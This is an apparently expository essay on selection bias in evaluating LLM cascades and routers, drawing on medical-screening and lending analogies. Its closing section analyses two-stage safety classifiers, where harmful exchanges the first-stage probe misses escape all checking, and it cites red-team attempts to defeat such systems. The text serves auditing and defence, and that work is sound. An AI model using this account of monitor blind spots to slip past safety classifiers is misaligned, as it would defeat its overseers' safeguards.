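Doctors often reserve the definitive test for people whose screening result looks bad. Studies that use only the people who had both tests then suffer from verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some go on to a biopsy:

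| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It uses the cancer rate among biopsied people with each scan result to estimate how many of the others with that result have cancer. Biopsies of 40 people with normal scans found five cancers, which implies 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. The same calculation gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans, so the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of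 57%. The correction also raises specificity, the share of healthy people with a normal scan, from 58% to 91%.

In a cascade, the scorer corresponds to the scan, and a wrong answer from the small model corresponds to the cancer. An operator who mostly grades requests that went on to the large model will conclude that the scorer catches nearly all of the small model's errors.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. This assumption would fail if people with normal scans sought a biopsy because they felt ill. Grading only the accepted answers that users complain about breaks it in the same way.

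A different distortion arises when the people a test clears are checked less carefully than the others, which can make the test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or near-normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. A cascade evaluation would have the same problem if it carefully graded the requests sent to the large model but counted every accepted answer as correct unless someone complained.

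*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. Judges may also notice things that no file records, so two defendants with identical files may differ in ways that affected the decision. A statistical model that fills in the missing outcomes from the files would then be wrong.

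Their method, contraction, compares only observed outcomes, so it doesn't have to fill in missing ones. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and removes those whom an algorithm ranks as riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The failure rate among the remaining defendants can then be compared with the stricter judge's.

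D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When an officer granted a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but there was no such record when the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have granted. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can give only a range for the algorithm's performance, as in the opening example of a changed exit threshold. The width of the range is proportional to the share of applications that only the algorithm would approve. A randomised trial of two lending policies can narrow the range, because each policy reveals some outcomes that the other would have hidden.

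*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when all the information behind the decisions was recorded. If experts always refuse a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes of that kind to learn from. The paper suggests using the experts' consistency as evidence that they were right. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but not for a scorer with a fixed threshold, which is consistent whether it is right or wrong.

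An operator who has stored a cascade's requests can usually run the large model on them later to get the missing answers. A court or a lender can't go back and reverse a past decision to see what would have happened. The operator's main obstacle is therefore the cost of running the large model. Exceptions include requests deleted for privacy, models no longer in service, and tasks in which the small model has already sent an email or changed a file.

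### Running the large model on a random sample

The simplest remedy is a forced run on a small share of live traffic. In a background run, often called a shadow run, it works as follows:

1. The small model answers, the scorer accepts the answer, and the user receives it as usual.
2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.05, it also sends the request to the large model.
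3. A grader compares both answers with the correct one, without knowing which model wrote which.
4. The log stores both answers, both grades, the scorer's rating and the 5% chance of selection.

An operator can instead send a random share of accepted requests to the large model and show users its answers. Those users wait longer, but the operator can observe how they respond, such as whether they ask the question again. This matters in a long conversation, because an answer generated in the background and never shown to the user doesn't influence the next turn.

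Suppose a cascade receives 10,000 requests and accepts the small model's answer on 8,000. A random 5% of these, 400 requests, also go to the large model. Graders find 40 errors that the large model would have avoided. The error rate in the sample is 10%, so the estimate for all accepted requests is 800. The 95% range is

8,000 × (0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400)) ≈ 565 to 1,035

From the log alone, the number could have been anything from 0 to 8,000. The cascade already made 2,000 calls to the large model, so the 400 extra calls add 20%. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many extra calls.

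Sending everything to the large model would fix those 800 errors but also replace some correct answers with wrong ones, so the net gain would be smaller. If graders found 16 such replacements among the 400, the operator would estimate 320 new errors and a net gain of 480, with a range of about 190 to 770 for the net gain. Counting only disagreements between the models would not distinguish the errors fixed from the errors introduced.

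### Weighting by the chance of selection

The sample need not give every request the same chance. An operator may want more evidence about answers that only just passed the threshold. Inverse weighting then corrects for the uneven selection:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum runs over the sampled requests, yᵢ is 1 for an avoidable error and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the request's chance of selection. A request with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 when selected, so on average it counts once.

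Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 accepted answers only just passed, and the operator samples 200 from each group:

| Accepted answers | Number | Sampled | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 55 | 5 | 275 |
| Well above the threshold | 7,000 | 200 | 15 | 35 | 525 |
| All | 8,000 | 400 | 70 | – | 800 |

Ignoring the weights would give an error rate of 70 in 400 and an estimate of 1,400. The weighted estimate is right on average, but its range of about 537 to 1,063 is slightly wider than before because fewer samples came from the larger group. In return, the operator learns much more about the answers that a small change in the threshold would affect.

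Weighting works only if every path has a nonzero chance of being run on every kind of request. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, state this condition as p(t | x) > 0 for every model t and every request x that can occur. A plain threshold violates it because the large model's chance of running is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, and no weight can make up for a request that never enters the sample. Very small chances meet the condition but make the estimate unstable, since a single error by a model that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being run would add 10,000 to the total. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

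The recorded chance of a background call also has to be the true one. If the software skips these calls when the servers are busy, and busy periods bring harder questions, a recorded chance of 5% is too high for those questions and biases the result.

A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a prediction. Suppose a statistical model predicts 700 avoidable errors among the 8,000 accepted requests, including 35 among the 400 that the operator sampled at random. Graders find 40. The prediction was 5 too low on the sample, and each sampled request stands for 20, so the estimate is

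700 + (40 − 35) / 0.05 = 800

If the predictions are good, the correction is small and the range narrows. The sample corrects even poor predictions on average, provided the selection probabilities are right. The method also works when those probabilities are wrong but the predictions are right.

### Rare and serious errors

A random 5% sample works well for counting common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose 8 of the 8,000 accepted answers give a dangerous dose of a medicine. The sample has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of missing all 8. By the rule for runs without a failure, a sample of 400 with no dangerous answers would still be consistent with up to about 60 among the 8,000. If the sample included one, the operator would estimate a total of 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator would need to sample about 31% of accepted requests, or 2,500 calls.

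Cronin and Vickers show that corrections are unstable when they depend on a few missed cases. In their scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also mention a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

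They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the true accuracy was 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 60% of people (about 3,000) had the definitive test, but almost none of those with low screening scores did, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.55 to 0.82. When only 10% (about 500) had it, spread fairly evenly over the scores, the range was narrower, from 0.68 to 0.82, even though far fewer people were tested.

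Targeted sampling puts more of the checks where serious errors are likely. Suppose a simple filter flags 200 of the 8,000 accepted requests as questions about doses, and this group contains 6 of the 8 dangerous answers. The operator sends all 200 to the large model, along with a random 200 of the other 7,800. The total is still 400 calls, but graders are now certain to see those 6 dangerous answers. Each error from the flagged group has a weight of 1, and each from the rest has a weight of 39.

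The random part still has only about a 5% chance of including either of the other two dangerous answers. It is worth keeping anyway, because only it can reveal a kind of error the filter's designers did not think of. Without it, the operator would never select requests outside the filtered group and could say nothing about them.

### Routers trained on partial logs

Routers are often trained on data in which every model has answered every request, but a service that sends each request to one model produces nothing of the kind. Tsiourvas and colleagues tested how much a router can learn from the thinner record. They took SPROUT, a collection of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models, and kept one model's answer per prompt. The table gives the average quality of the answers that each trained router obtained, with cost ignored:

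| Training method | Quality |
|---|---|
| Standard method, no allowance for selection | 66.9 |
| Separate prediction of the outcome for each model | 83.3 |
| Doubly robust estimates, then pick the best model | 83.5 |
| Doubly robust estimates, router trained directly on its choices | 85.0 |
| Every model's answer available | 86.0 |

The best method recovered nearly all of the loss. Most of the improvement came from predicting each model's outcome separately, which uses no inverse weights. Adding the doubly robust estimates gained only 0.2 points. Tsiourvas and colleagues take the gap between the standard method and the others as evidence for correcting selection bias, but the experiment provides little support for weighting itself.

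The simulated log was also easier to work with than a real one. Better models were only moderately more likely to be the one kept. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives even the worst model on a prompt about a 3% chance of being kept. A cascade with a fixed threshold never runs the large model on requests where it accepts the small model's answer, and none of these methods can recover what the large model would have answered.

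Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026), in *RouterWorld*, found much larger losses. They ran seven open models on about 48,000 single questions, trained routers on all the outcomes or on one random model's outcome per question, and compared 13 routing methods. Their efficiency score is zero for a wrong answer. For a right one it is

(time of the fastest correct model / time of the chosen model) / log₂(r + 1)

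where r is the chosen model's place among the correct models, in order of speed. If the fastest correct model takes one second and the router picks the third fastest, which takes four, the score is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125.

With partial logs, accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 percentage points and the efficiency score fell by more than 0.16. One method, Avenger, sent every question to the largest model, which raised its accuracy from 45.9% to 89.1% and lowered its efficiency score from 0.37 to 0.15. Li and colleagues explain that if the logs never include two models' answers to the same question, a router can't learn that a faster model would also have been right, so it favors larger models. A user who cares more about correct answers than about speed would prefer the router trained on partial logs, despite its lower efficiency score.

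Selection bias can't explain this result, because each model had an equal chance of supplying the outcome. Any router's accuracy could be estimated fairly from the log by keeping only the questions on which the logged model matches the router's choice and giving each a weight of seven. But the efficiency score depends on which of several models would have been right on the same question, and that can't be determined from a log with one answer per question. Running all the models on a small sample of questions would provide the data needed to estimate both accuracy and efficiency.

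In another experiment, the routers' own choices determined which outcomes they received next. After five rounds, two standard methods had hardly improved. BaRP, which learns from the reward of the model it chose and keeps trying alternatives, improved from 0.294 to 0.320. Although this is a small gain by one method, it fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that the variety of observations matters more than their number. Li and colleagues also trained routers on logs from three other selection policies, and no router achieved a better efficiency score than the policy that produced its log.

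*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how to choose requests for feedback when an operator can get it on only a few. Its method can select informative prompts from earlier requests, whereas a simpler method is limited to the current prompt. On RouterBench, a public set of prompts with several models' answers, using earlier prompts led to better routing decisions, which gives operators a reason to store requests. But a sample chosen to train a router is not necessarily suitable for estimating an error rate, which requires each request to have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

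### Two-stage safety classifiers

Safety classifiers often form a cascade. Claude Opus 5 has a two-stage cybersecurity check like Fable 5's, in which a separate classifier model evaluates only the traffic that a probe flags. According to Anthropic's system card, the decision to block a conversation combines the outputs of both stages.

The classifier can't catch what the probe never passes on. The share of harmful exchanges that the system blocks is

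P(probe flags | harmful) × P(system blocks | harmful and flagged)

If, hypothetically, the first stage flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the second-stage classifier blocks 99% of those, the system blocks 89.1% overall. A perfect second-stage classifier would raise this only to 90%. Grading the flagged exchanges measures only the second stage's rate, so the records could look excellent while about one harmful exchange in ten went through.

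Designers can reduce this risk by making the first stage over-sensitive, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes the design on which Opus 5's safeguards are modelled. For an early version, the researchers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. That is a sensible use of known cases, but the threshold may work less well on kinds of harm missing from those examples.

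A later version used a probe as the first stage. In a shadow run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. These figures are good evidence of how much compute the system uses and how rarely it would interrupt users, but they don't show how many of the 94.5% that stopped at the probe were harmful.

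Cunningham and colleagues looked for those misses by paying people to try to defeat the whole system, so a failure at either stage would count. The testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older system. The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance. If attempts were independent and the old rate still held, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time.

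They also ran the classifiers on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from such tests. Each classifier could score every exchange, so they could compare cascades with no verdicts missing. The probe and a separate classifier tended to make different errors, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the cascade, however, the average applies only to exchanges that the probe passes on to the classifier. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the classifier never scores it and can't correct the error.

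Random sampling during deployment could in principle fill this gap, but harmful exchanges are probably too rare. Suppose the probe leaves 945,000 of a million exchanges unflagged, and 10 of the unflagged exchanges are harmful. Running the classifier on a random 1% of the unflagged exchanges would add 9,450 calls to the usual 55,000, with less than a 10% chance of including even one harmful exchange. A better plan would be to focus on exchanges that scored just below the threshold or concern sensitive topics, add known harmful examples, and keep a small random share of the rest. People would still need to grade some of the results, because the classifier can also be wrong.

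*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. A more expensive language model judges only the exchanges that score between them. This saves calls to the language model but leaves the probe's confident alarms and clearances unchecked, so an audit would need samples of both.

The choice of test data can reproduce the same gap. To test how Opus 5's safeguards treat requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. If those probes tend to miss some kind of request, the test set will contain few examples of it, and results on the rest will not reveal the problem. Requests that people wrote or collected without the probes would provide an independent check.
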